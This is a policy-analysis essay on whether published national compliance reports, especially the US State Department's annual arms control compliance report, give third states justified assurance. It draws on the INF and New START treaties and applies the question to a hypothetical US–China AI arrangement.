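# Published national compliance reports as assurance for third states, from arms control to a US–China AI arrangement

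## Why outside states depend on what the two parties publish

In a bilateral arms control agreement, two governments promise each other to limit or give up certain weapons. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) counts five such agreements on nuclear forces that the United States and the Soviet Union signed before the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The United States and Russia signed three more between 1993 and 2010.

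Third states are countries that are not parties to a bilateral agreement but whose interests depend on whether the parties keep it. In the 1980s the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads, could reach targets throughout Europe. Moscow also kept 162 of them east of the Urals to threaten China, according to Wolfgang Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. West Germany and China were not parties to the 1987 treaty that abolished the SS-20, but both had a large stake in whether Moscow actually scrapped the missiles.

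A third state has few ways to find out whether two other countries are keeping an agreement. Most countries have few satellites or spies of their own, so they rely largely on what the two parties choose to publish. The best-known such publication is the report that the US State Department must send Congress each year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The department makes much of it public. The question is how far foreign readers should believe such a document, and whether published judgments by Washington and Beijing could assure other countries that the two were keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence. That agreement is hypothetical. As of December 2026, the United States and China have a channel for AI incidents and a shared statement on human control of military AI, but nothing that either side verifies. The evidence therefore has to come from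 arms control, where governments have been publishing accusations of noncompliance for some forty years.

Assurance here means a justified rise in a third state's confidence that the parties are keeping their agreement. A soothing report that its author would have written whether or not the parties were complying may raise confidence, but it does not justify the rise.

### Monitoring, verification and judgment

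People use "verification" loosely, for everything from a satellite pass to a president's accusation. Monitoring is collecting facts about what the other side has and does. Verification, in the narrow sense, is comparing those facts with the obligation. A compliance judgment is a government's conclusion about whether the other side has kept its word. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 paper from the US Congressional Research Service, applies "verification" to the whole process and divides it into more steps, but its main division is also between the technical work of collecting and refining data and the essentially political work of deciding what the data mean for compliance.

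The Votkinsk missile factory in Russia illustrates the distinction between monitoring, verification and assessing compliance. Under the 1987 treaty, the plant had stopped producing the SS-20 but kept assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The second stages of the two missiles looked alike and differed in length by a few centimetres. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the perimeter and could measure, and later X-ray, large cargo as it left. Taking the measurements was monitoring, and comparing them with the known dimensions of the banned SS-20 was verification. As Richter explains, the inspectors' reports had to be factual, and the rules left it to governments to judge whether Moscow was complying.

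Sometimes both sides accept the facts and disagree only about whether they amount to a violation. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the two powers to put large early-warning radars on the periphery of their territory, facing outward, so that the radars could not guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. Soviet officials did not deny that the radar existed, but argued that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and suggested a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site. The accusation was correct, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. But Podvig and Woolf point out that the radar had little military significance. They also note that the United States went public shortly after President Reagan had announced a missile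 defence programme incompatible with the same treaty, when accusing Moscow helped to answer the programme's critics.

Most of the monitoring behind such findings comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, used to watch another country from outside its territory. A government would run these systems with or without a treaty, whereas on-site inspections exist only because a treaty provides for them. The treaties of the 1970s did not define the term. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, complained in 1985 that negotiators had defined far more trivial things in meticulous detail while leaving this one open to each side's interpretation. As a result, when Washington announces that it has found nothing through national technical means, a third state does not know what those systems could have detected.

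### Who could look, and who could not

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the end of May 1991, they had destroyed 2,692 missiles and carried out more than 630 on-site inspections. The Reagan Library's text of the INF Treaty (1987) gives the right to inspect only to "each Party". The two parties exchanged six-monthly updates on missile numbers and locations through dedicated communication centres, and inspectors had to keep what they learned confidential.

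Washington deliberately kept other states out of the INF Treaty, insisting on a bilateral treaty to keep strategic matters under national control. Moscow had wanted a multilateral one, mainly so that West Germany would have to scrap its own shorter-range missiles. But many of the American missiles were in Belgium, Britain, Italy and West Germany, and the Netherlands had a missile base, though no missiles had arrived there yet. Soviet inspectors could hardly visit these sites without the hosts' consent, so Washington made a separate agreement with the five countries in December 1987. The US Department of Defense has put it online as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*. Each host got advance notice of inspections on its soil, could nominate an official to the escort party, and could ask for a briefing afterwards.

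This arrangement gave third states limited assurance, because the briefing came from the United States, the inspected party, and concerned American missiles. The five hosts gained no right to see anything concerning the SS-20s aimed at their own cities. For that, they could read what the parties published, ask Washington as an ally, or rely on their own intelligence services. China also had SS-20s aimed at it but had no alliance with Washington.

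Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, and after that the parties themselves had only national technical means to verify compliance. When Washington later accused Moscow of fielding a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, no one had recent shared data to test the charge against.

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It again provided for inspections and a detailed exchange of data, and this time the negotiators specified what could be made public. Article VII, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026), allowed each party to publish data on its own forces. A party needed agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for implementation problems, to publish what it had learned about the other. The two sides had to keep site coordinates, diagrams and the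 unique identifiers of individual weapons secret unless both agreed otherwise, and only the overall totals were free for release.

Hans Kristensen reported in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, a 2011 analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, that the first public fact sheet contained "just six numbers", three for each country. Russia's deployed missiles and bombers numbered 521, down from 630 in the last release under the earlier START treaty. Outsiders could see that the force had shrunk, but could no longer tell which missiles had been removed. Kristensen had estimated 534, so a well-informed private analyst could confirm that the official figure was plausible. But he warned that growing uncertainty about the two arsenals could undermine predictability for the other nuclear powers and make it harder to draw them into arms control.

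One of those six numbers was Russia's declaration that it had 1,537 deployed warheads. Up to ten times a year, American inspectors could go to a Russian base, pick one missile and count the warheads on it. Third states could not do this, so they could only rely on the fact that the United States had been able to look and had not objected. Relying on a rival's silence is fairly safe as long as the rival is really looking and would speak up about a problem.

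### Cheating, and looking away together

A third state wants to know whether either party is cheating and whether the two are jointly hiding or tolerating something. Evidence that settles one question may be worthless for the other.

The parties' suspicion of each other helps outside states when the danger is cheating, because each party has the means to watch the other and a motive to complain. It helps against joint concealment only if one party has a reason to expose it. Joint concealment does not require a conspiracy, since the New START rule on publication was already an agreement to keep certain facts from everyone else. The consultative commissions are a milder case. Podvig and Woolf credit them with resolving numerous technical disputes, because the parties could share data and work out compromises that allowed the treaty to go on. Most of those compromises were probably sensible,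 but in each one two governments decided how much irregularity they would accept, and other countries had no say.

The parties may also judge violations by their own security rather than that of outside states. The American standard has been to detect "militarily significant" violations in time to respond, which means significant to the American military. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* covering 2024, which is separate from the annual compliance report, the State Department found Russia in breach of several provisions but declined to determine that the breaches threatened the national security interests of the United States. That may well have been right for the United States, but a breach it can tolerate may still endanger Poland or Japan. Under an AI arrangement, two leading powers might likewise excuse much in each other that would alarm countries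 with no comparable systems.

### National judgments and international findings

In some fields, a third state can consult an international body as well as the parties themselves. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, monitors nuclear energy programmes to make sure they remain peaceful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The agency sends its own inspectors, and a board of 35 member governments decides whether a state has broken its obligations under the agency's inspection agreements. The board's decision is an international finding, the conclusion of a body that answers to many states, whereas a national judgment is one government's own conclusion about whether a state has kept an agreement.

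Politics can affect the IAEA's findings as well as national ones, because governments vote on its board and have allies. But the agency's inspectors do not work for the accused state's rival, and governments with conflicting interests have to make its decisions together. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties set up no autonomous organisation to collect data or rule on disputes, and each party decided for itself whether the other was complying. A third state looking at such a treaty can therefore hope for at most two national judgments, each from a government with a stake in the answer.

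### Three conditions for assurance

A compliance judgment of this kind can assure others only if the state that publishes it knows whether the other side is complying, is willing to report either answer, and is open to checking by readers who have no reason to trust it.

A party to a treaty can quickly lose knowledge of the other side's forces. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, recounts that the United States and Russia agreed to halt New START inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that Russia then refused to restart them and suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia also stopped providing data. In its report on 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits, but it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead cap by a small number for part of the year and could not determine that it had stayed within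 the cap. It explained that the lost inspections and declarations had supplied information that national technical means could not provide on their own. The United States, which has perhaps the best satellites in the world, had moved some way towards the position of a third state. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

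A government's willingness to report accurately is harder for outsiders to judge, because it depends on the government's other aims. It may withhold a true accusation to protect a negotiation or an intelligence source, or press a weak one to justify a weapon it already plans to build. It helps readers to know which of these a government tends to do, though that can change with the administration.

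Openness to checking lets an outsider find out whether a report's author had the knowledge and candour to be relied on. The State Department put further information on its 2024 findings in a classified annex, so a foreign ministry could read the conclusion but had to take the rest on trust. The same problem affects a government's figures about itself. In May 2023 the United States voluntarily announced that it had 1,419 deployed warheads (*The Moscow Times*, *Pressing Russia, US Shares Nuclear Warhead Data Under Treaty*, 2023). Washington certainly knew the number and was plainly willing to give it. But inspections had halted on both sides, so Russian officers could not count the warheads on a missile at an American base, and third states had never had the right to.

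## How the US compliance report is written and worded

Congress created the compliance report for its own use. Section 2593a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the President to send it by 15 April each year to six congressional committees, the three in each chamber that oversee foreign affairs, the armed services and intelligence. The main text must be unclassified, but the section does not require it to be published. Foreign governments that read the report are not its intended audience, and its contents reflect what American legislators wanted to know.

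### What the law requires

The Secretary of State prepares the report, and the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, must concur in it. The Secretary must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, but does not need their agreement. Until 1999, a separate body, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote the report and had to consult the intelligence chief, whose agreement was not required. Congress added that requirement when it moved the agency's work into the State Department.

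For every agreement on which compliance questions exist, the report must describe each significant issue and the efforts to settle it with the other country, assess any damage to American interests, and recommend remedies. The law does not require an assessment of damage to other countries. In 1999 Congress added a duty to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. The report must also summarise the underlying intelligence in detail, but the whole summary can go into the classified annexes. Congress is therefore entitled to the evidence, but the public gets only a list of questions, and how complete that list is depends on what the executive thinks it practicable to release.

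That list is incomplete. According to *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (2020), by Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, the Reagan administration stated in its 1985 report that there were further issues it would not disclose. The State Department warns in the latest known edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), that some findings may appear only in secret or top secret annexes, so a country's absence from the public report does not mean that Washington believes it is complying.

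Countries that do appear in the report tend to stay in it. Another rule from 1999 requires the executive to keep discussing an issue in the report until it is resolved and Congress has received a detailed account of how. Burma's entry in the 2025 edition rests on suspicions about past nuclear work that the department set out in 2011 and 2012, and it contains nothing new under the headings for conduct and analysis. Syria is still listed as in violation for failing to declare a reactor that was destroyed in 2007. A foreign reader therefore has to check whether an entry describes a country's conduct in the last year or an older issue that it has never explained.

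Presidents have not always met the deadline. Just Security's *Cooking the WMD Books*, by a former official of the bureau that drafts the report, counts only two editions in George W. Bush's eight years as president, in 2001 and 2005. Ford also cites one from 2003, but neither source mentions any for 2006 to 2008. Under a provision Congress added in 2015, if the President misses the 15 April deadline, the Director of National Intelligence must send the committees a separate unclassified assessment of other countries' adherence by 15 June, with a classified annex if necessary. This assessment would come directly from the people who collect and analyse the intelligence, without passing through the State Department's lawyers and negotiators, but it would not have to cover US conduct.

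### From seven Soviet cases to a worldwide survey

The first report dealt with one country. Congress asked for it in the arms control agency's funding legislation for 1984, and President Reagan sent it to Congress on 23 January 1984. The message and fact sheet (Reagan Library 1984) cover seven matters, including chemical and biological weapons, the radar near Krasnoyarsk, the encryption of missile-test data and the size of underground nuclear tests.

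The administration declared some Soviet actions to be violations outright and stated others with varying confidence. It called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, the testing of a new intercontinental missile a "probable" one, and several nuclear tests a "likely" breach of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons. It added that the evidence on the nuclear tests was ambiguous and that it had reached no definitive conclusion about them.

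Moscow eventually admitted the radar violation, which the United States had charged with more confidence. The more hesitant charge, about nuclear tests, was wrong. Ford writes that joint experiments with the Soviet Union from 1987 onwards showed that it had not been cheating. Two cases cannot establish how reliable the grading was, but a foreign ministry that had heard only "the Americans accuse Moscow of seven violations" would have missed the grades, which were the most useful information in the document.

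For some years the report covered only Soviet noncompliance. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan counted four such reports to Congress in three years, one of them by an independent advisory committee. The report had become annual by February 1991, when President Bush sent an edition with a *Letter to Congressional Leaders*, but it still covered only Soviet noncompliance. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the US government worried more about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to other countries, and a 1994 law widened the report accordingly. The 2025 edition, at 51 pages, has entries on nine countries, from Armenia to Uzbekistan, under treaties on nuclear, biological and conventional forces, and chapters on missile exports, chemical weapons and nuclear testing.

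Ford reads 35 years of these reports as evidence that Moscow cheated more when relations with Washington were bad and less when they were good. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if Washington were simply more willing to accuse Moscow when relations were bad, and the reports alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The history of the INF Treaty, which Ford also recounts, shows how slowly a charge can reach the public. Russia began flight-testing the banned 9M729 in 2008, according to a US under secretary of state. In each edition from 2010 to 2013, the State Department wrote that there had been "no issues raised" under the treaty since the previous report. The United States first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013, and first accused it publicly in the 2014 edition. The phrase was accurate as long as Washington had not complained to Russia. It may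 not have been meant to conceal anything, since American analysts may not have understood the early tests. Either way, a government would have been wrong to read it as saying that Russia was complying. Critics at home were already complaining that the report was vague. *Annual Compliance Report* (2012), by Baker Spring and Michaela Dodge of the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that year's edition "an exercise in ambiguity".

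### Who drafts it

According to the 2025 edition, the State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability led the work and supplied the legal and policy expertise, while the intelligence agencies supplied most of the facts. The State Department (2024) gave the same description under a different president. Officials start from the exact language of the obligation. They then weigh what they know about a country's activities from intelligence, inspections, open sources and diplomacy, including what the country has told them.

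The former official who wrote in Just Security remembers the process as tedious, serious and highly regimented, and says the department used to consult allies, and the countries named in the report, before posting it. An ally that sees a finding in advance can ask questions, or object that its own intelligence services disagree, while the text can still change, but third states without such access see only the finished report.

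In July 2025, the State Department merged the bureau that led the 2025 edition with the bureau responsible for nonproliferation. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary in charge, described the merger to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026) and complained that the two bureaus had often been at odds.

### The parts of an entry

A standard entry has four parts: the US finding, an account of the country's conduct, an analysis of that conduct under the treaty, and a description of efforts to resolve the matter and next steps. The amount of evidence in the second and third parts varies greatly between entries.

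The 2025 entry on Iran is one of the fullest. The State Department found that Iran had not manufactured a nuclear weapon in 2024 but was in violation of Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires it to accept international safeguards on its nuclear material. The conduct section describes uranium particles that the IAEA found at two undeclared sites, an unexplained discrepancy of about 30 kilograms of natural uranium, and Iran's refusal to supply early design information for new nuclear facilities. It also quotes Iran's denials. The analysis links the unanswered questions to Article III. The last part lists diplomatic steps, including two resolutions by the IAEA's board.

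Much of the Iran entry concerns things that the department does not call violations. The department describes Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium, including 182.3 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%, under the heading "Additional Context of Concern", and acknowledges that producing enriched uranium does not in itself breach the NPT. It also says elsewhere that it makes no findings solely about possible future violations. Yet in the Iran finding itself, it states that the country's activities could put it in a better position to build a weapon if it chose to. A hurried reader could easily mistake that warning for part of the violation.

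### Violations, concerns and adherence

The report's terms depend on whether a commitment is legally binding and whether the United States has reached a determination about a state's conduct. A "violation", or "non-compliance", is any act or omission that the United States has determined to be contrary to a state's obligations under a binding international agreement. A "compliance concern" means that the United States has reason to believe a state may have broken such an obligation but has not made a determination because the facts or the law are in doubt. For political commitments, which are not legally binding, the State Department uses the term "adherence".

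| Kind of promise | The United States has reached a determination | Doubt about fact or law remains |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding obligation | Violation, or non-compliance | Compliance concern |
| Political commitment | Non-adherence | Adherence concern |

In its 2025 entry on North Korea, the State Department found the country in violation of its safeguards obligations and not adhering to the joint statement from the 2018 Singapore summit, which was a political commitment. Early reports did not distinguish violations of legal obligations from failures to adhere to political commitments. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a "violation" for giving inadequate notice of a military exercise, although the Helsinki Final Act, which called for the notice, was a political document.

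The labels do not measure how dangerous the conduct is. Failing to provide a building's design information on time can be a violation, while a possible biological weapons programme may be only a concern. In the 2019 edition, the State Department said it lacked the information to determine whether China had eliminated its past biological warfare programme. It expressed concerns about China's compliance but did not declare a violation, in a passage reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report on Adherence to and Compliance* (2019). A neighbour of China might reasonably worry more about this possible programme than about many proven breaches elsewhere.

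The definitions also do not include a standard of proof. "Determined" might mean that officials were nearly certain, or that they found one reading of the evidence clearly better than the rest. The terms used in 1984, such as "almost certainly" and "likely", were untidy, but they conveyed degrees of confidence that a choice between violation and concern does not.

Some findings use none of these labels, so the reader has to work out where the department placed the burden of proof. In 2025 it wrote that the available evidence "does not support a conclusion" that Burma had violated the NPT. In 2019 it wrote that the available information did not allow it to conclude that Russia had met its duty to destroy its old biological weapons programme or turn it to peaceful use. The wording is similar, but the department looked for evidence of a violation by Burma and for evidence of compliance by Russia.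 Each approach may be reasonable, since Russia had acknowledged inheriting an offensive programme and owed an account of it. A third state should still bear in mind that Washington could have written the reassuring sentence about Burma and the suspicious one about Russia even if it had known nothing at all.

Plain statements of compliance are rarer in the public text, but until 2020, according to Ford, the department consistently reported that Russia was complying with New START. This kind of finding is the most valuable for assurance, because the department was crediting a rival that it was accusing of breaking several other agreements.

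### How the United States judges itself

The report begins with American compliance. The law requires a detailed assessment of it, including any substantive questions raised during the year and any corrective action. In the 2025 edition, the State Department concluded that the United States had complied with all its arms control obligations in 2024. The department explained that when another country formally raises a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm that all actions were in compliance". A review meant to confirm compliance is a weak inquiry, and the department itself decides which concerns are legitimate. Its 2025 self-assessment mentions no specific complaint by another country.

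The department sometimes responds to accusations against the United States. In the 2019 edition, it rejected Russian charges that American target missiles, armed drones and the Aegis Ashore missile defence system broke the INF Treaty. The report gives the department's own summary of the charges, followed by its reasons for rejecting them.

By 2024 the United States was withholding New START data, notifications and missile-test information from Russia and refusing to facilitate Russian inspections. The State Department did not count any of this as a violation. It argued that these were lawful countermeasures against earlier Russian violations, since international law allows a wronged state to suspend some of its own duties if it gives notice and keeps its response proportionate and reversible. It also pointed out that the United States had taken no countermeasure on the treaty's limits on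 nuclear forces. The legal argument is respectable and the sequence of events supports it, but it depends on Russia having been in breach first and on the American response being proportionate, and the United States judged both points itself.

The section on chemical weapons gives outsiders more that they can check. The department reported that the United States had finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, and that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that oversees the ban, had verified the destruction. A sceptical government can ask the organisation about that instead of relying on Washington.

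### The short report of April 2019

The law's safeguards met their best-documented test in 2019. On 16 April, the day after the deadline, the State Department posted an unclassified report on its website, took it down, and put it back the following day without explanation. It was 12 pages long, against 45 the year before. (The former official in Just Security counted 16 and 49.)

Readers could easily see what the State Department had dropped from the report. Jonathan Landay and Arshad Mohammed of Reuters noted in *Dispute Flares Among U.S. Officials Over Iran Arms Control Report* (2019) that the report no longer covered the INF Treaty or New START, and that five paragraphs of "country concerns" had replaced the usual detailed assessments under the NPT. In that section, the department raised the possibility that Iran had kept an archive of past nuclear work, which Israel had revealed the year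 before, so that it could resume a weapons programme. The department did not mention that American intelligence and the IAEA had judged that Iran ended its programme in 2003 and had complied with the 2015 nuclear deal.

Five people with knowledge of the matter told the two reporters that intelligence agencies and some State Department officials thought the document was slanted. A congressional aide said it was "piling inference upon inference" to paint a frightening picture. Three of the sources said Yleem Poblete, the assistant secretary whose office drafts the report, had disagreed with her superior, Andrea Thompson. Two said Poblete had wanted to include news stories and opinion pieces in a report traditionally based on legal analysis of intelligence.

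A department spokeswoman gave a different account. She said that careful assessment of all relevant information had informed the judgment on Iran, and that the department had published what it had in order to meet the legal deadline. She said a fuller unclassified version would follow once officials had reviewed which parts of the classified report they could release, and that the American position on Russia's violation of the INF Treaty was clear.

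In a U.S. Congress letter of May 2019, three Democratic chairmen of House committees, Eliot Engel, Adam Schiff and Adam Smith, told Secretary of State Mike Pompeo that the report broke the law. Their most damaging point was that the classified annex, which they could read, contained dozens of paragraphs already marked as unclassified, many of them similar to passages the State Department had published in earlier years. They also argued that the law did not allow the department to submit several unclassified versions of different lengths. They demanded a briefing and documents by 23 May, and Reuters (2019) reported that the department missed that date.

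Most of the allegations about motive came from anonymous officials or political opponents of the administration, but anyone could check the report's length and omissions by comparing it with its predecessor. Haste probably explains the missing Russian material better than a plan to mislead, because the administration was about to leave the INF Treaty over Russia's violation and had every reason to publicize the violation. Haste is a weaker explanation for why so much of the remaining text concerned Iran, or why paragraphs that were already unclassified had to wait for a declassification review.

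The fuller version, published on 22 August, was less alarming about Iran. According to Shannon Bugos, in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns* (2019), the department wrote that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a nuclear device, and that the archive had revealed no evidence of continuing weapons work. It still suspected that Iran had kept the documents to help with any future decision to seek a weapon. For the previous four months, foreign governments had seen that suspicion published without the findings that qualified it.

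The opposite complaint appeared on the same day. In *Sources say Pompeo Aides 'Softened' Iran Report Despite Signals Intelligence* (2019), James Rosen reported US officials' claims that an earlier draft had described intercepted evidence of Iranian attempts to buy items associated with nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines. The published version mentioned only "concerns" about possible violations. Removing intercepts from a public document may simply protect a source. But if the officials were right, the final wording understated what Washington knew, whereas the critics in April thought the department had insinuated more than it knew. Outsiders could not tell which was closer to the truth.

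The intelligence chief's concurrence does not assure readers that intelligence officers agreed with the report. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, in *Schiff, Engel, and Smith Demand Briefing and Documents* (2019), noted that the April report had gone out with the required concurrence, even though intelligence officers were reportedly among those who objected to it. The law does not require the department to print such objections.

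### Later editions

In 2020 the State Department again sent a short text first, but this time openly labelled it an executive summary. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that it further emphasised the Iranian archive. Ford said the full unclassified version and the classified annexes would follow after review, much as the department had said the year before. Unlike the April 2019 version, the summary contained findings on Russia, including its conduct under New START, the chemical and biological weapons conventions and the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

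This time the argument was about timing. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists objected that the administration was accusing others on little evidence while abandoning arms control agreements of its own. Ford instead argued that persistent Russian violations had led directly to the American decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The two views are partly compatible, because a government can report a real violation and also choose when to emphasize it.

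The 2025 edition covered the last full year of Joe Biden's presidency but appeared under Donald Trump. The State Department noted this in the introduction and added that future assessments would take into account the new administration's approach to arms control. Web and news searches up to December 2026 found neither a 2026 edition nor a substitute report from the Director of National Intelligence.

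## How much evidence the report discloses

How far readers can check the compliance report's conclusions varies greatly from one entry to the next, even when the entries use the same label. In the latest edition, the State Department applies the word "violation" both to Iran's dealings with nuclear inspectors and to North Korea's biological weapons work, but it gives measurements in kilograms for Iran and no site or quantity for North Korea.

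This reference uses its own rough scale, not the department's, to compare entries. At disclosure level 0, the department publishes only its finding. At level 1, it describes conduct in general terms, such as research on toxins. At level 2, it names an object, a place or a date. At level 3, it gives data or samples that an outsider can test.

Applying the scale takes some judgment. Each entry below gets the highest level reached by any evidence for its main charge. A name or date counts only if it helps an outsider know where to look. An outsider is anyone outside the US government, including international inspectors. Naming Novaya Zemlya, for example, adds nothing to an accusation of secret Russian nuclear testing, because it is well known as Russia's Arctic test site.

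### The 2025 edition, entry by entry

In the April 2025 edition, the State Department assessed other countries in 14 entries. Four of them concern the Vienna Document, a 2011 political agreement in which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe promised to exchange data on their armed forces every December and to accept inspections. The entries do not cover New START, chemical weapons or the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which the department covers in separate reports.

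| Entry | US finding | Level | Most specific public evidence | Stands without the annex? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and Russia, nuclear testing moratoria | Continuing concern | 0 | None | No |
| Burma, NPT | No violation shown, concern about past work | 0 | None (details in the 2011 and 2012 editions) | Not on this edition alone |
| Russia, Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Compliance concern | 1 | Unannounced tests at some time since 1996 | No |
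| North Korea, Biological Weapons Convention | Violation | 1 | A list of capabilities | No |
| Iran, Biological Weapons Convention | Compliance concern | 1 | Research at unnamed military-linked institutes | Only as a doubt |
| China, Biological Weapons Convention | Compliance concern | 2 | Former production sites in Beijing and Lingbao | In part |
| Russia, Biological Weapons Convention | Violation | 2 | Building work at a named military institute | In part |
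| Syria, NPT | Violation | 3 | Uranium particles at a destroyed reactor | Yes |
| Iran, NPT | Violation | 3 | Uranium particles at two sites, about 30 kg unexplained | Yes |
| North Korea, nuclear safeguards | Violation | 3 | Reactor activity, published photographs | Yes |
| Armenia, Kyrgyz Republic, Russia and Uzbekistan, Vienna Document | Non-adherence | 3 | Missing annual data | Yes |

Half of the 14 entries reach level 3, which is better than the report's reputation suggests. But as far as the text shows, American intelligence supplied none of the level 3 evidence. The IAEA collected the uranium particles in Iran and Syria. For North Korea, the department relied on the IAEA and on North Korea's own state media. The IAEA observed that the main reactor at Yongbyon stood idle from mid-August to mid-October 2024, long enough to refuel it, and state media published photographs of Kim Jong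 Un touring a uranium enrichment plant.

Any Vienna Document member can check the entries on missing annual returns against its own files, because every member should have received the same returns. Uzbekistan last sent its data in 2003 and the Kyrgyz Republic in 2014. The department also used public sources to show that the two had held military exercises without notifying other members. The Russian-led Collective Security Treaty Organization had announced three exercises in the Kyrgyz Republic in press releases, and Uzbekistan had hosted Indian troops at Termez from 15 to 28 April 2024.

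A stricter reader might put Iran and Syria at level 2, because a foreign ministry cannot ask for one of the IAEA's swabs and test it in its own laboratory. But the ministry can compare the American account with the agency's reports and weigh Iran's answer, which the department quotes: no nuclear activity or storage ever took place at Turquzabad, one of the two sites. Iran and the IAEA largely agree on the facts about the missing design information. Iran says it has suspended the rule that requires it to provide this information, and the IAEA replies that Iran cannot do so on its own. An outsider can form a view on that dispute without access to intelligence.

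### What would stand without the annex

The seven entries at level 3 would lose almost nothing without the classified annexes. They include most of the report's least serious charges. A missing data return is easy to prove and, in the Kyrgyz case at least, poses little threat. The accusations about biological weapons are far more serious, and most of the evidence for them, if it exists, is not public.

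In the Russian biological entry, the department found that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program". Its most specific evidence is that renovation continued in 2024 at the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, where Soviet scientists once worked on turning viruses into weapons. An outsider could check the building work, but it is equally consistent with defensive research. The department has better evidence that Russia has never given a full account of the Soviet programme, whose existence President Yeltsin confirmed in 1992. Members of the convention exchange annual declarations, and the department says Russia's have consistently reported nothing new on biodefence and have never revealed the military sites. Another member could confirm that. The public text therefore supports the finding that Russia has failed to account for the old programme, but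 readers have to take Washington's word that Russia runs a weapons programme today.

The evidence in the entry on China is more uneven than its level suggests. The most specific evidence is about the years before China joined the convention in 1984. The department names Beijing and Lingbao as the places where China made biological weapons, but dates that production to before 1972. The sites still matter because China had a duty to destroy or convert whatever remained of the programme and, according to the department, has never mentioned either place in its declarations. On recent activity, the department says only that Chinese military medical institutions did research in 2024 on toxins with "potential" weapons applications. It does not name an institution or a publication, so that part of the entry would be level 1 by itself.

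The disclosed evidence alone would not support the finding that North Korea has a biological weapons programme. The department lists what the country could do, from growing bacteria to delivering agents with sprayers and poison pens, but many countries with a pharmaceutical industry could do much of the same. On Iran's biological research, the disclosed evidence would support only a doubt, which is close to how the department presents it. The department admits that it has trouble telling some of Iran's permitted research from prohibited work, and that it does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open.

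The two entries on nuclear testing disclose the least evidence. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Russia must give notice of certain underground tests. The department reports no new developments for 2024, but recalls that earlier editions assessed that Russia had conducted tests without notice since 1996. It gives no date, number or size for these tests. The section on testing moratoria, the voluntary promises by China and Russia not to test, is two short paragraphs long. It begins with a qualified statement: "For the unclassified Compliance Report, no new adherence issues" had come up. It then repeats an old concern about both countries. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* pointed out that the section does not mention a Chinese test in June 2020, which US officials alleged ten months after the report came out. A foreign reader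 in 2025 could not tell whether Washington did not yet believe in such a test or was keeping it in the annex.

What the State Department discloses also changes from year to year. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it covered only Russia under the Biological Weapons Convention in 2018 and added profiles of other countries in 2019. The 2023 edition had a chapter on the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, the pledges Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to cut back shorter-range nuclear weapons. The 2025 edition omits that chapter without explaining why. The matter may have moved to the annex, or officials may have lost interest in it.

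Compliance is harder to document than a violation. The assessment in the 2025 edition that should most reassure Iran's neighbours is that Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024, but this is a level 0 finding inside a level 3 entry. The IAEA's measurements do not establish it. The agency's director general said he could not give an assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful while Iran left questions about the two sites unanswered. Uranium particles can show that something happened at a site, but no comparable sample can show that nothing happened anywhere in the country. A third state that wants to confirm an agreement is being kept needs this second kind of evidence.

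### Graded wording in the New START report

A government can also say how sure it is of its findings, which is easier than publishing evidence. The *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* of January 2025, which the department appended to the 2025 compliance report, is the best recent example.

Most of the report's findings, such as that Russia refused inspections and meetings of the treaty's consultative commission, are undisputed statements of fact. The two governments disagree only about whether Russia's suspension of the treaty was legal.

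The department had to estimate whether Russia had complied with the warhead cap. It had "high confidence" that there had been no large breach, but judged that Russia was "probably close" to the cap for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it "by a small number". It called this a serious compliance concern.

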